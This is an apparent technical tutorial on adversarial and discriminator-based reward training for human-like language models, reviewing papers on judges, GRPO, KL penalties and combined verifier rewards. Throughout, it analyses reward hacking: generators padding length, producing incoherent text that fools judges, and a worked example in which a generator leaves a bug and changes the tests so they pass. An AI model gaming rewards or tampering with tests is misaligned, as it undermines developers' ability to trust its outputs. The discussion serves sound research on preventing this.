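Zhang and colleagues first tried the easier approach of asking an existing model whether a text sounds human. Their prompt told the judge to look for disjointed sentences, emotion that doesn't fit the context, formulaic phrases and sudden changes of tone. When they trained against such a judge, the reward kept rising while the outputs became stranger.

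One of these outputs is a speech against "secular morality" that calls the reader a friend, a hero and a light, and trails off into "you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled it human with a confidence of 95 out of 100. Its explanation was that the repetition and fragments showed a person whose emotions were too strong to put into words. Training against a judge that accepts incoherence as a sign of sincerity would reward the generator for producing incoherent text.

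Zhang and colleagues collected outputs like this as hard cases and tested six judges on them, as well as on an ordinary test set.

| Judge | Accuracy on test set | Accuracy on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trained discriminator, reply only | 90.83% | 90.6% |
| Trained discriminator, with conversation | 89.45% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.72% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 43.66% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small general model | 43.28% | 50% |
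| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.13% | 12.5% |

Zhang and colleagues think the general models failed because their developers trained them to be helpful and harmless, not to recognise human speech. That may be right, but the test set probably came from the same corpus as the trained discriminators' training data, which would favour them in the comparison. The comparison also covers only models from 2025 and what they call a moderate amount of prompt engineering.

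A machine wrote all of the hard cases, so accuracy on them is the share that a judge labelled "machine", and a judge that labelled everything "machine" would score 100 per cent. The set also seems small. Zhang and colleagues don't give its size, but the percentages are consistent with 96 examples.

### The discriminator that won both tests

The discriminator that read only the reply did better on both tests, yet Zhang and colleagues rejected it. They report that training against it caused severe reward hacking, in which the generator perfected natural-sounding wording and ignored logic.

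They provide little evidence for this. They don't publish a training curve from that run, a sample of its outputs or a count of incoherent replies. They do publish a smooth curve for the discriminator they kept, but that run also used a separate reward for empathy, so the curve doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect.

Still, the problem they describe is easy to believe. A discriminator that sees only the reply "Sorry about the lid. New one's going out today" must give it the same score whatever the customer asked. If that score is high, the generator can send the reply to everyone. An ordinary test set would hardly reveal this, because most replies in it, whether from staff or a normal model, fit their conversations.

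Test accuracy is an average over the outputs that happen to be in the test set, while reinforcement learning searches for the outputs that the judge gets wrong. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the generator's replies is of a kind that always passes as human, and the judge catches all the others. It is right about 99.9 per cent of machine replies. Now train the generator with the KL penalty from the previous sections and $\beta$ at 0.1. The best trade-off multiplies the probability of the replies that pass by $e^{1/0.1}$, about 22,000, and rescales. Their share becomes

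$$\frac{0.001 \times 22{,}000}{0.001 \times 22{,}000 + 0.999} \approx 0.96.$$

Outputs that exploit the judge's one mistake now make up 96 per cent of what the generator writes. A judge with many more errors could do less harm if its errors followed no pattern the generator could learn.

That explains how the more accurate discriminator could be worse for training, but not why the other one did so badly on the hard cases. The 1.4-point gap on the test set might be noise, but the 59-point gap on the hard cases is not, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain it. Perhaps they presented the hard cases without conversations, as in the one example they print, so this discriminator lacked much of its usual input. Or perhaps training it to check coherence between turns made it more likely to accept bizarre wording. In that case, a generator trained against it might learn again to produce the speech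 about secular morality.

A more useful test would be to train a generator briefly against each discriminator and have people read the highest-scoring replies next to the messages they answer. Any nonsense the readers found could go into the next set of hard cases. More hard cases of the current kind wouldn't settle the question, because those all came from fooling a prompted judge.

### An accurate judge that rewarded length

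Echo-N1's empathy reward, an approval reward, is a better-documented example of the same problem. Zhang and colleagues trained two judges on the same pairs of better and worse replies. One was WorldPM, a numerical reward model with 72 billion parameters, and the other was a generative model with 32 billion.

WorldPM chose the better reply in 98.00 per cent of familiar cases and 78.29 per cent of unfamiliar ones, compared with 93.30 and 69.00 per cent for the generative judge. The generative judge's test was slightly harder, because it had to choose correctly with the two replies in both orders. But when Zhang and colleagues used WorldPM as the reward, replies grew to the maximum length within a few training steps. Reply length did not jump this way when they trained with the generative judge.

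The problem came from the data. Zhang and colleagues had kept only high-scoring replies as the "better" examples, and these were usually longer than the "worse" ones. WorldPM apparently learned to prefer longer replies, which nearly always gave the right answer on the test set but stopped working once the generator started padding its replies. A developer could check for this shortcut before training by counting how often the preferred reply in a pair is the longer one.

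Zhang and colleagues conclude that numerical reward models are easy to exploit, but their experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the generative judge also compared each reply with a fixed reference answer and gave a yes-or-no verdict. When they gave WorldPM a reference answer, the hacking began after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000, and yes-or-no rewards also delayed it. Neither change prevented the hacking, so the type of judge may well matter, but they compared only one model of each type.

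### Whether Echo-N1 sounds more human

The starting model scored 2.85 on the human-likeness part of CharacterEval, a public benchmark. It reached 3.08 after supervised fine-tuning and 3.12 after reinforcement learning, so most of the improvement came before any judge was involved.

The gains in empathy look much larger. In 30 simulated conversations with distressed users, the starting model succeeded in none and Echo-N1 in 14. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the conversations, and it had also written the reference answers used in training. Four general models, including Gemini, rated how natural the conversations sounded, even though Zhang and colleagues had just shown that such models are poor at recognising human speech. Zhang and colleagues report no human ratings, and they have a commercial interest in the result, since they chose some of their benchmarks to suit their company's product team.

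### Evidence from simulated users

Gul and colleagues provide stronger evidence about the choice of judge, because they trained the same simulator with several rewards for naturalness. They counted a conversation as natural if at least one of three detectors scored it 0.5 or higher. One of the three was Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text that they did not use in training.

| Reward for naturalness | Conversations that passed | Text Pangram took for human |
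|---|---|---|
| Frozen discriminator | 11.3% | 10.1% |
| Prompted judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 13.1% |
| Prompted judge, picking the real conversation from a pair | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| None | 42.0% | 34.4% |
| Co-trained discriminator | 71.8% | 59.2% |

Three of the four naturalness rewards made the simulator sound less natural than it did with no such reward. When Gul and colleagues tested the prompt for the judge that picked from pairs, it was right 71 per cent of the time, well above chance, but training against that judge still made the simulator sound less natural. With a frozen discriminator, the simulator reached the maximum reward within 75 steps by writing fewer, longer messages.

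The co-trained discriminator has an advantage, but a smaller one than the table suggests. After supervised fine-tuning alone, 68.2 per cent of the simulator's conversations already passed. Gul and colleagues also trained a fresh discriminator for each finished simulator, and on average it gave the final version's conversations a 9.4 per cent chance of being real, down from 25.3 per cent before reinforcement learning. The co-trained discriminator seems mainly to have limited the loss of realism caused by the other rewards, which were for sticking to the task.

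Prompted judges remain common all the same. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), for example, describes human-like training with a prompted judge and a self-reward scheme instead of a dedicated discriminator. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had some success with a prompted judge when they trained a model to imitate particular people. Their judge reads a person's earlier messages, then compares the person's real reply with the generated one. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real reply seems more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the generated one does. The reward is

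$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

A score of 4 is a tie and the cap is 5, so the generator gains by seeming slightly more human than the real person but earns nothing extra for going further. Wang and colleagues added the cap because the judge had rated replies from early runs as substantially more human than the real ones, which they took as a sign of reward hacking. They also penalised replies whose length differed too much from the real one's. In chat, people picked the trained model's reply over the real person's 57 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent after supervised fine-tuning alone.

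This doesn't necessarily contradict Gul and colleagues. Their prompted judges had 9 billion parameters, while Wang and colleagues used a judge with 397 billion and also used the person's history, the cap and the length penalty. Nobody has yet tested which of these differences matters. Wang and colleagues also warn that a generator may learn to exploit the blind spots of their frozen judge.

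## Running the training loop

Once a developer has a discriminator, the generator has to be trained against it, and each model keeps changing what the other needs to learn. In November 2025, Chi and colleagues at Microsoft Research published a complete algorithm for this called generative adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The larger model here is GPT-5-Chat, so the generator learns to imitate another model's writing rather than a person's.

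The algorithm needs only text from the person or model it copies. The shop could replace GPT-5-Chat's answers with its staff's replies and run the same code, but the published results measure only how well the method copies an AI model.

### The algorithm

Chi and colleagues sampled 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chats and collected GPT-5-Chat's answer to each. They trained five generators from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The discriminator starts as a copy of the generator, plus a layer that turns its internal state after the last token into a score.

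Training begins with a warm-up, which is one pass through the data (an epoch). The generator does supervised fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers while the discriminator practises telling those answers from the generator's. Two more epochs repeat these steps:

1. The generator samples eight answers to a prompt.
2. The discriminator reads the prompt with each answer and scores the answer.
3. An update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.
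4. The discriminator trains on eight pairs, each containing GPT-5-Chat's answer and one of the generator's.

If $y_h$ is the demonstration, $y_g$ the generator's answer and $D$ the discriminator's score, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(D(y_h) - D(y_g)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When the demonstration scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. When it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the discriminator's parameters shift much more.

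The generator's update uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others for the same prompt. If the eight scores are $r_1, \dots, r_8$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The shop's four replies from earlier scored 0.05, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.20. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.21, so their advantages are −0.96, 1.67, −0.48 and −0.24. Only the short apology has a positive advantage, so training makes only that reply more likely. Chi and colleagues add a KL penalty with a weight of just 0.001. Their largest generator took about 30 hours to train on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

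### A better answer or a closer copy?

To test the generators, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt and rated both answers. A generator's result is its share of the two ratings, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter generator on prompts from the same collection as the training data:

| Model | Result | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
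| GPT-5-Chat | 51.7 | 329 |
| Generator before training | 50.0 | 322 |
| After supervised fine-tuning only | 50.6 | 319 |
| After adversarial training | 52.1 | 439 |

The trained generator scores slightly higher than GPT-5-Chat, the model it copies. But this test barely separates the two models even before training. On another set of 80 questions, the untrained generator scored 50.0 and GPT-5-Chat scored 49.9.

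Human raters also preferred the adversarially trained models' answers to those of the original and supervised models. In almost every comparison, they chose the adversarial model's answer more than half the time and the other model's answer less than 30 per cent of the time.

These results measure approval, and the evidence on resemblance is less favourable to adversarial training. The supervised model's answers are about as long as GPT-5-Chat's, while the adversarial model's are a third longer. The supervised model's answers also share more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat's. Chi and colleagues think that supervised fine-tuning memorises local phrasing while adversarial training captures overall style. This is plausible, but they don't report whether anyone could tell the answers apart.

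A later run of the same algorithm suggests that a discriminator could. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, researchers at Meta AI and the University of Missouri used it to train a 7-billion-parameter generator. The discriminator scored GPT-5-Chat's answer above the generator's in 89 per cent of new comparisons, averaged over the adversarial stage.

### What carries over to human demonstrations

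The four steps stay the same when people write the demonstrations, but the data differ. GPT-5-Chat answered 200,000 prompts in one style, while the shop has a few thousand replies from many employees.

In a toy experiment, Chi and colleagues trained a generator that could produce only one peak to match a distribution over ten numbers with several peaks. Supervised fine-tuning spread the generator's outputs over all the numbers, whereas adversarial training concentrated them on the peaks it could reach. This concentration may help a small model copy an assistant, but it could make the shop's generator sound like a single employee.

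In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on simulated robot tasks. They found that the best settings depended on whether a person or a program had supplied the demonstrations, and concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones.

The advantage of a co-trained discriminator seems to carry over. Gul and colleagues trained simulated users on real people's messages, and the simulated users sounded far more natural with a co-trained discriminator than with a frozen one.

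### Warming up both models

Chi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter generator with each half of the warm-up removed in turn. The full method scored 50.8. The score fell to 49.7 without the generator's warm-up, a drop they attribute to the discriminator telling the two models apart too easily at the start. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the score was 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from supervised fine-tuning alone.

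Orsini and colleagues saw something similar with robots. Supervised pretraining gave their agents a much better start, but the benefit usually disappeared quickly because the updates began to depend on untrained networks, including the discriminator. Warming up the generator alone may therefore be wasted effort. Damani and colleagues, whose demonstrations come from people, train their discriminator for 20 steps before updating the generator.

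How much the supervised stage helps also depends on how many demonstrations there are. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained a 3-billion-parameter generator against a small discriminator that sees eight features of each answer, such as its length. Despite the title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations for their main experiments. Another model compared each trained generator's answers with those of the original model:

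| Training | Wins with 4,000 demonstrations | Wins with 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Supervised, then adversarial | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With 500 demonstrations, adversarial training did nearly as well without the supervised stage. With 4,000, about as many as the shop has, skipping that stage lowered performance by almost 14 points.

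A larger discriminator didn't improve Chi and colleagues' results. Their 3-billion-parameter generator scored 48.9 with a discriminator of the same size and 47.8 with one of 7 billion parameters. They think the two models need to be evenly matched, though a gap of about a point is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Comparing pairs of answers

A discriminator can also learn from individual answers, each labelled "demonstration" or "generator", using a cross-entropy loss. For the 3-billion-parameter generator, this method scored 47.9, compared with 48.9 for the pairwise loss and 47.5 for supervised fine-tuning alone.

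The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the discriminator doesn't have to learn whether answers about tax law generally look more machine-written than answers about kettles. GRPO would remove any such difference between prompts anyway when it subtracts the group's mean.

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes another difficulty with judging answers separately. As the generator's answers become more like the expert's, a judge that sees one answer at a time ends up guessing, and its rewards become noise. The paper's method shows the judge an expert answer beside the generator's and lets it declare a tie, an option that proved crucial in the experiments. Chi and colleagues' discriminator gets only part of this benefit because it scores each answer without seeing the other, although its training loss compares pairs.

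### Why the ideal score is the logarithm of a ratio

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the person or model being copied writes answer $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that the generator does. Suppose the discriminator gets two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and has to identify the demonstration.

If $y_1$ is the demonstration, then the generator wrote $y_2$, and the probability of that combination is $p(y_1)\,q(y_2)$. The probability of the reverse is $p(y_2)\,q(y_1)$. The pairwise loss treats the difference between the two scores as the logarithm of the odds, so the best difference is

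$$D(y_1) - D(y_2) = \log\frac{p(y_1)\,q(y_2)}{p(y_2)\,q(y_1)} = \log\frac{p(y_1)}{q(y_1)} - \log\frac{p(y_2)}{q(y_2)}.$$

One rule gives the right difference for every pair:

$$D^*(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} + c.$$

The constant $c$ can differ between prompts because it cancels when the discriminator compares two answers to the same prompt. Goodfellow and colleagues' ideal discriminator contains the same information, since its score is a probability whose log-odds are $\log(p/q)$.

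*Persistent Negatives* has an example with two kinds of answer, A and B. The model being copied gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the generator has these probabilities reversed. The ideal scores are $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, for A and $\log(0.2/0.8)$, or −1.39, for B. The gap of 2.77 between these scores pushes the generator toward A.

### Frozen and co-trained discriminators

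The ratio also shows why freezing even a perfect discriminator can mislead the generator. In the example, a co-trained discriminator stops favouring A once the generator gives A 80 per cent of the time. A frozen discriminator keeps scoring A 2.77 higher, so without a KL penalty the generator learns to give A every time.

The right KL penalty would prevent this. As the section on choosing a reward explained, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies each starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, this factor is exactly $p/q$, which turns the generator's distribution into the one it should copy. With $\beta = 0.5$, A makes up 98 per cent of answers instead of 80. Developers can't rely on getting an exact match, because it also requires an ideal discriminator and rewards that GRPO hasn't rescaled.

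Real discriminators also make mistakes. For comparison with their main method, Chi and colleagues warmed up a generator, trained a discriminator on its outputs for two epochs and then froze the discriminator. After about 300 steps of training against it, the generator began reward hacking, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. They saw no such collapse when they trained the discriminator alongside the generator, though the earlier table shows that some generators trained this way also gave longer answers.

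According to Wiliński and colleagues, one cause is that a discriminator trained only against the generator's early outputs can keep rewarding a feature that no longer distinguishes the generator's outputs from the demonstrations. For instance, if the staff's replies are longer than the generator's at first, a frozen discriminator may keep rewarding length well after the generator's replies have become the longer ones.

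### Keeping some of the generator's older outputs

A co-trained discriminator can forget older faults if it sees only the newest outputs, so Gul and colleagues at Meta and Missouri also train theirs on earlier ones. They keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, each with a prompt, GPT-5-Chat's answer and the generator's answer. Half of every discriminator batch comes from this pool, while the generator still trains only on its newest answers. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) used a similar method for simulated robots in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, training the discriminator on stored outputs from all stages of training.

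In the example with A and B, suppose recent versions of the generator gave each answer half the time. Mixing their answers equally with the current ones gives A a probability of 0.35 and B a probability of 0.65. The gap in ideal scores becomes

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.35} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.65} \approx 2.01,$$

down from 2.77. The discriminator still prefers A but reacts less strongly to the latest change in the generator.

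That smaller gap wouldn't change a GRPO update when there are only two kinds of answer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so if two of the eight answers are A and six are B, the advantage of A is 1.73 with either gap. As the paper acknowledges, the pool affects the update only when it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing, which requires at least three different scores.

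Old outputs can also push the generator too far. Suppose the generator has reached the correct proportions, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, but the pool still holds equal numbers of each. The mixture is 65 per cent A, so A's ideal score is still 0.77 higher than B's and the generator moves past its target. This pool covers only about 16 training steps, so the pressure should fade fairly soon. It would last longer with a pool that goes back to the start of training, like the one Gul and colleagues use.

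The researchers tested the pool on two generators, with three training runs each for the old and new methods. Three AI judges rated the answers, and the pool's average gains over Chi and colleagues' method were between 1.0 and 2.0 percentage points. The pool did better in all 24 combinations of generator, judge and test set, but these combinations share prompts and reference answers, so the results are far from independent.

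In a single run of each method, the discriminator's accuracy on new comparisons fell below one half six times in 748 updates without the pool and once with it. In those cases, it mostly scored the generator's answers above GPT-5-Chat's. Average accuracy was slightly higher with the pool, 90 per cent against 89, so there is no sign here that the generator became harder to detect.

### When all eight scores are nearly the same

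Dividing by the standard deviation can turn tiny differences in score into large differences in advantage. If the shop's four replies had scored 0.2480, 0.2535, 0.2490 and 0.2495, their advantages would still be −0.96, 1.67, −0.48 and −0.24. Score differences this small may be just noise in the discriminator.

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with Chi and colleagues' method. In about 8.5 per cent of groups, the standard deviation of the eight scores was less than 0.15 times that of all scores at that step. This share hardly changed over 1,500 steps.

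They trace the problem to the pairwise loss, which rewards the discriminator for separating GPT-5-Chat's answers from the generator's but not for ranking the generator's answers against one another. If GPT-5-Chat's answer scores 2 and two generated answers both score 0, the average loss is 0.13. If the generated answers score 1 and −1 instead, their mean is unchanged but the loss rises to 0.18.

This argument assumes that the score of GPT-5-Chat's answer is fixed. But across many prompts, an ideal discriminator would rank some of the generator's answers above others, because GPT-5-Chat is more likely to have written them. The measurements suggest that a real discriminator often doesn't learn those differences well enough.

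To fix this, Cui and colleagues add a term to the discriminator's loss that pushes each group's scores toward a bell-shaped distribution. They also amplify the larger differences before updating the generator. Fewer than 2 per cent of groups stayed below the threshold, and in each of these the generator had written eight identical answers. They report consistently better ratings from AI judges and people.

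Training the discriminator to spread out its scores has a drawback when the reward is for human-likeness. A generator that matches people perfectly should get the same score for every answer. The discriminator would still rank those answers, so the generator would keep changing when it should stop.

### How the sign of a reward can change the length of a conversation

Chi and colleagues' discriminator gives each answer a single score. Adding a constant to every score has no effect because GRPO subtracts the mean, but it does matter if a developer scores each message in a conversation and adds up the rewards.

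Suppose the discriminator can't tell the generator from a person and gives each message a probability of 0.5. Researchers commonly turn that probability, $D$, into a reward in one of three ways:

| Reward for each message | Value at $D = 0.5$ | Total for 3 messages | Total for 10 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.69 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| $\log D$ | −0.69 | −2.1 | −6.9 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

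The first reward is never negative, so the generator earns more by keeping the customer talking. The second is never positive, so the generator loses less by ending the conversation early. Both incentives are unrelated to how the staff behave.

Kostrikov and colleagues identified this bias in adversarial imitation learning, where the discriminator scores every action. An agent with positive rewards may walk in circles near the expert's path instead of reaching the goal. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, worked out when circling pays. Imagine that the agent is one step from the goal and that each expert-like action earns $R$ while any other action earns nothing. Finishing earns $R$ once. Alternating forever between a wrong action and a right one earns

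$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,R,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Circling pays better whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.62. At the common setting of 0.99, it pays about 50 times as much as finishing.

Jena and colleagues ran experiments in small grid worlds where an agent had to reach a square or open a door. Agents almost never succeeded with the positive reward. With the negative reward, they always reached the goal in an empty room, even when the researchers replaced the discriminator with a constant of 0.5. Agents trained with the constant learned nothing from the demonstrations and reached the goal because that was the only way to stop the penalties.

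Success in such a task is therefore poor evidence of imitation. Orsini and colleagues found the same problem in robot tasks where longer runs usually meant better performance. Positive rewards did much better than the alternatives, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers corrected for the bias.

Kostrikov and colleagues' correction treats the end of a run as a state of its own and lets the discriminator learn a reward for it, so an agent gains from stopping only if the expert would have stopped too. Jena and colleagues object that this doesn't distinguish good endings from bad ones. In one of their tasks, opening any of four doors ended the run, but only opening the red door counted as success. Agents trained with the correction succeeded 26 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for agents trained with the neutral reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$.

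The neutral reward isn't always neutral in practice. Kostrikov and colleagues note that early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the agent, the reward is mostly negative and agents learn to end the episode quickly. In Orsini and colleagues' study, with the correction in place, the neutral reward did best with demonstrations from programs, but the positive one did best with human demonstrations. Whichever reward the shop uses, it would be useful to check whether its generator's conversations are about as long as the staff's.

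### A cheaper method with a single snapshot

Chen, Wang and colleagues (April 2026) proposed in *SODA* to train without a discriminator. Before any training, they sample one answer to each prompt from the generator and pair it with GPT-5-Chat's answer. After a short supervised warm-up, they train on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer, here GPT-5-Chat's, relative to the rejected one. They call the method semi on-policy because the rejected answers come from the generator but never change.

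If $\pi_w$ is the generator after warm-up and $y_0$ the answer from before it, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h)}{\pi_w(y_h)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0)}{\pi_w(y_0)}\right).$$

This is the discriminator's pairwise loss with a different score, namely how much training has raised the log-probability of an answer, multiplied by $\beta$.

Chen and colleagues' method matched or beat the adversarial method in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. They copied the adversarial scores from Chi and colleagues' paper instead of running that method under their own conditions. For a 7-billion-parameter generator on eight H100s, training with Chen and colleagues' method took about 4 hours instead of 40 and used 27 per cent less memory per chip.

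The rejected answers need to come from the generator itself. When Chen and colleagues used another small model's answers instead, the score of their 3-billion-parameter Qwen generator fell from 49.2 to 48.0. Resampling the generator's answers during training also lowered the score, to 48.5 when done after 100 steps and 47.8 after 200. Chen and colleagues explain that the improved generator's answers were no longer clearly worse than GPT-5-Chat's, which weakened the contrast.

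That explanation makes sense for copying a better model, but human-likeness is a different goal, because a staff reply is still the human one even when the generator's is better. The fixed snapshot also brings back the problem of the frozen discriminator. The ratio result implies that the ideal solution multiplies the probabilities after warm-up by $(p/q_0)^{1/\beta}$, where $q_0$ describes the generator before training.

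In the earlier example, staff opened a tenth of their replies with an apology and the generator six tenths. Suppose that warm-up reduces the generator's share to two tenths. With $\beta = 1$, the final share of apologies is

$$\frac{0.2 \times (0.1/0.6)}{0.2 \times (0.1/0.6) + 0.8 \times (0.9/0.4)} \approx 0.018.$$

The generator now apologises in fewer than 2 per cent of replies, because the snapshot still penalises it for a habit that warm-up had mostly corrected. Real training may stop well before it reaches this solution. But GPT-4o's ratings of answer quality wouldn't reveal the problem, so the shop would have to count the apologies itself.

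### Choosing a set-up

| Choice | What speaks for it | Symptom when it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Co-trained discriminator | Stops rewarding a habit once the generator shows it as often as people do | Accuracy on new outputs swings widely or falls below half |
| Frozen discriminator | Simple, and rewards stay comparable throughout training | Reward keeps rising while replies grow longer or more alike |
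| Single snapshot with DPO | About a tenth of the training time, with no discriminator to balance | Habits that people show occasionally almost disappear |
| Warm-up for the generator | Gives the discriminator some good outputs to reward | The discriminator recognises nearly every output from the first step |
| Warm-up for the discriminator | Makes the first rewards informative | The generator gets worse as soon as adversarial training begins |
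| Pairwise loss | Ignores differences between prompts, and beat cross-entropy by a point | Average scores drift, so they can't show progress over time |
| Older outputs in the discriminator's batches | Makes it harder for old faults to return | The generator overcorrects a fault it had already fixed |
| Dividing advantages by the group's spread | Keeps updates similar in size across prompts | Nearly identical replies get very different advantages |
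| Positive reward for each message | Did best with human demonstrations in robot tasks, after correction for bias | Conversations drag on |
| Negative reward for each message | Suits tasks that should end quickly and can end only in success | Conversations end before the customer's problem is solved |
| Neutral reward for each message | Favours neither length when the discriminator is unsure | Conversations end early at the start of training |

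## Rewarding human-likeness without losing correctness

A discriminator can train the shop's generator to sound like the staff, but it won't reliably stop the generator from promising the wrong refund. A program could check the refund against the order, but not the tone. Damani and colleagues, at MIT, combine the two kinds of reward in a method they call VARL, short for Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning. They multiply the verifier's verdict by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the output:

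$$R(x,y) = V(x,y)\cdot D(\phi(y), x).$$

$V$ is 1 if the output passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the output is human, and $\phi$ is the feature map, which selects the part or summary of the output that the discriminator sees. The reward is zero for a wrong answer and increases with $D$ for a correct one.

### Multiplying or adding

Suppose the shop also wants the generator to fix bugs in its refund calculator, and has its programmers' old fixes as demonstrations. The generator produces four fixes, with these invented scores:

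| Fix | Passes the tests? | Discriminator's score | Multiplied reward | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a small edit | Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Correct, but rewritten from scratch | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Leaves the bug and changes the tests | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Wrong, with a small edit | No | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The four fixes rank in the same order under both rules, but addition gives far more reward for passing the tests. Changing the tests receives about two thirds of the best fix's reward under addition, and a twelfth under multiplication.

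This matters most when the generator can't solve the problem. Suppose it changes the tests in one attempt and makes an honest mistake in the other three, each of which scores 0.60. The reward for tampering is then 0.45 higher than for an honest mistake under addition, and still 0.05 higher under multiplication.

That protection disappears if GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, as it does in Chi and colleagues' algorithm. The tampered fix would then have an advantage of 1.73 under either rule. Damani and colleagues leave out the division, citing recent practice, but the choice probably helps here.

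### Why the reward is the raw probability

A developer could convert the discriminator's probability into a reward in other ways. These are the values for an output that passes:

| Reward | $D = 0.1$ | $D = 0.5$ | $D = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | −2.20 | 0 | 4.60 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$ | 0.33 | 1 | 9.95 |
| $D$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The first is the neutral reward from the previous section. It doesn't suit multiplication, because a correct answer that looks machine-written gets −2.20 while a wrong answer gets zero, so the generator would get a higher reward for answering wrongly. The next two are never negative but have no upper limit, so an output that the discriminator wrongly scores close to 1 can dominate the update. The raw probability avoids both problems.

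Let $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ be the shares of human outputs and of the generator's passing outputs that have features $z$. With an ideal discriminator, the average score of a passing output is

$$A = \sum_z \frac{p(z)\,q(z)}{p(z)+q(z)} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_z \frac{(p(z)-q(z))^2}{p(z)+q(z)}.$$

The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions match and 2 when they don't overlap. The average score is therefore one half for a perfect match and falls toward zero as the distributions separate.

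Imagine that half of a generator's successful stories have an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of human stories. An ideal discriminator that sees only the tone gives an ominous story

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.5} \approx 0.17$$

and any other story $0.9/(0.9+0.5)$, or 0.64. A successful story now earns almost four times as much if it isn't ominous. The average score is 0.40.

Damani and colleagues say that multiplication makes resemblance secondary to correctness. This is true for a single output, but training can still give up some correct answers for greater resemblance, because the expected reward is the pass rate times $A$. A generator that passes 70 per cent of the time with $A = 0.40$ has an expected reward of 0.28. One that passes only 60 per cent of the time but matches people perfectly, with $A = 0.50$, has an expected reward of 0.30. A developer who can't accept fewer correct answers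 should track the pass rate separately.

### Training the discriminator on outputs that pass

The discriminator is trained on human outputs and only those generated outputs that pass the verifier. A failed output earns zero reward whatever score the discriminator gives it, so recognising it has no effect on the generator. Training on failed outputs could also do harm, because the discriminator might learn to look for broken code and miss differences in style. Outputs that pass by tampering stay in the training data, so the discriminator can learn to recognise them.

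Damani and colleagues take half of the machine examples from the latest passing outputs and half from a random sample of all earlier ones. To keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the generator, they also skip its update whenever its accuracy on the newest batch reaches 80 per cent. These measures reduced the instability of adversarial training but didn't eliminate it.

### Three experiments

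| | Bug fixing | Stories | Arithmetic with a flawed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
| Training and test examples | 22,000 and 500 | 25,000 and 200 | 15,000 and 800 |
| Source of demonstrations | Competitive programmers | Reddit users | o4-mini, an AI model |
| Verifier | Unit tests | An AI judge's preference | A test file that the generator can change |
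| Result with VARL | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65% | Win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22% | True accuracy rose from 20% to 60% |

In each experiment, Damani and colleagues compared VARL with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on the verifier's reward alone, and training on the discriminator's reward alone. For stories and arithmetic, all the reinforcement learning started from the supervised model. For bug fixing, it started from the original model, because the demonstrations contained finished code without reasoning.

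### Fixing bugs without rewriting the program

Every model was prompted to correct the program without rewriting it from scratch. Verifier-only training raised accuracy but still led to full rewrites. VARL achieved similar accuracy with edits about as small as human edits, measured by the number of tokens inserted or deleted.

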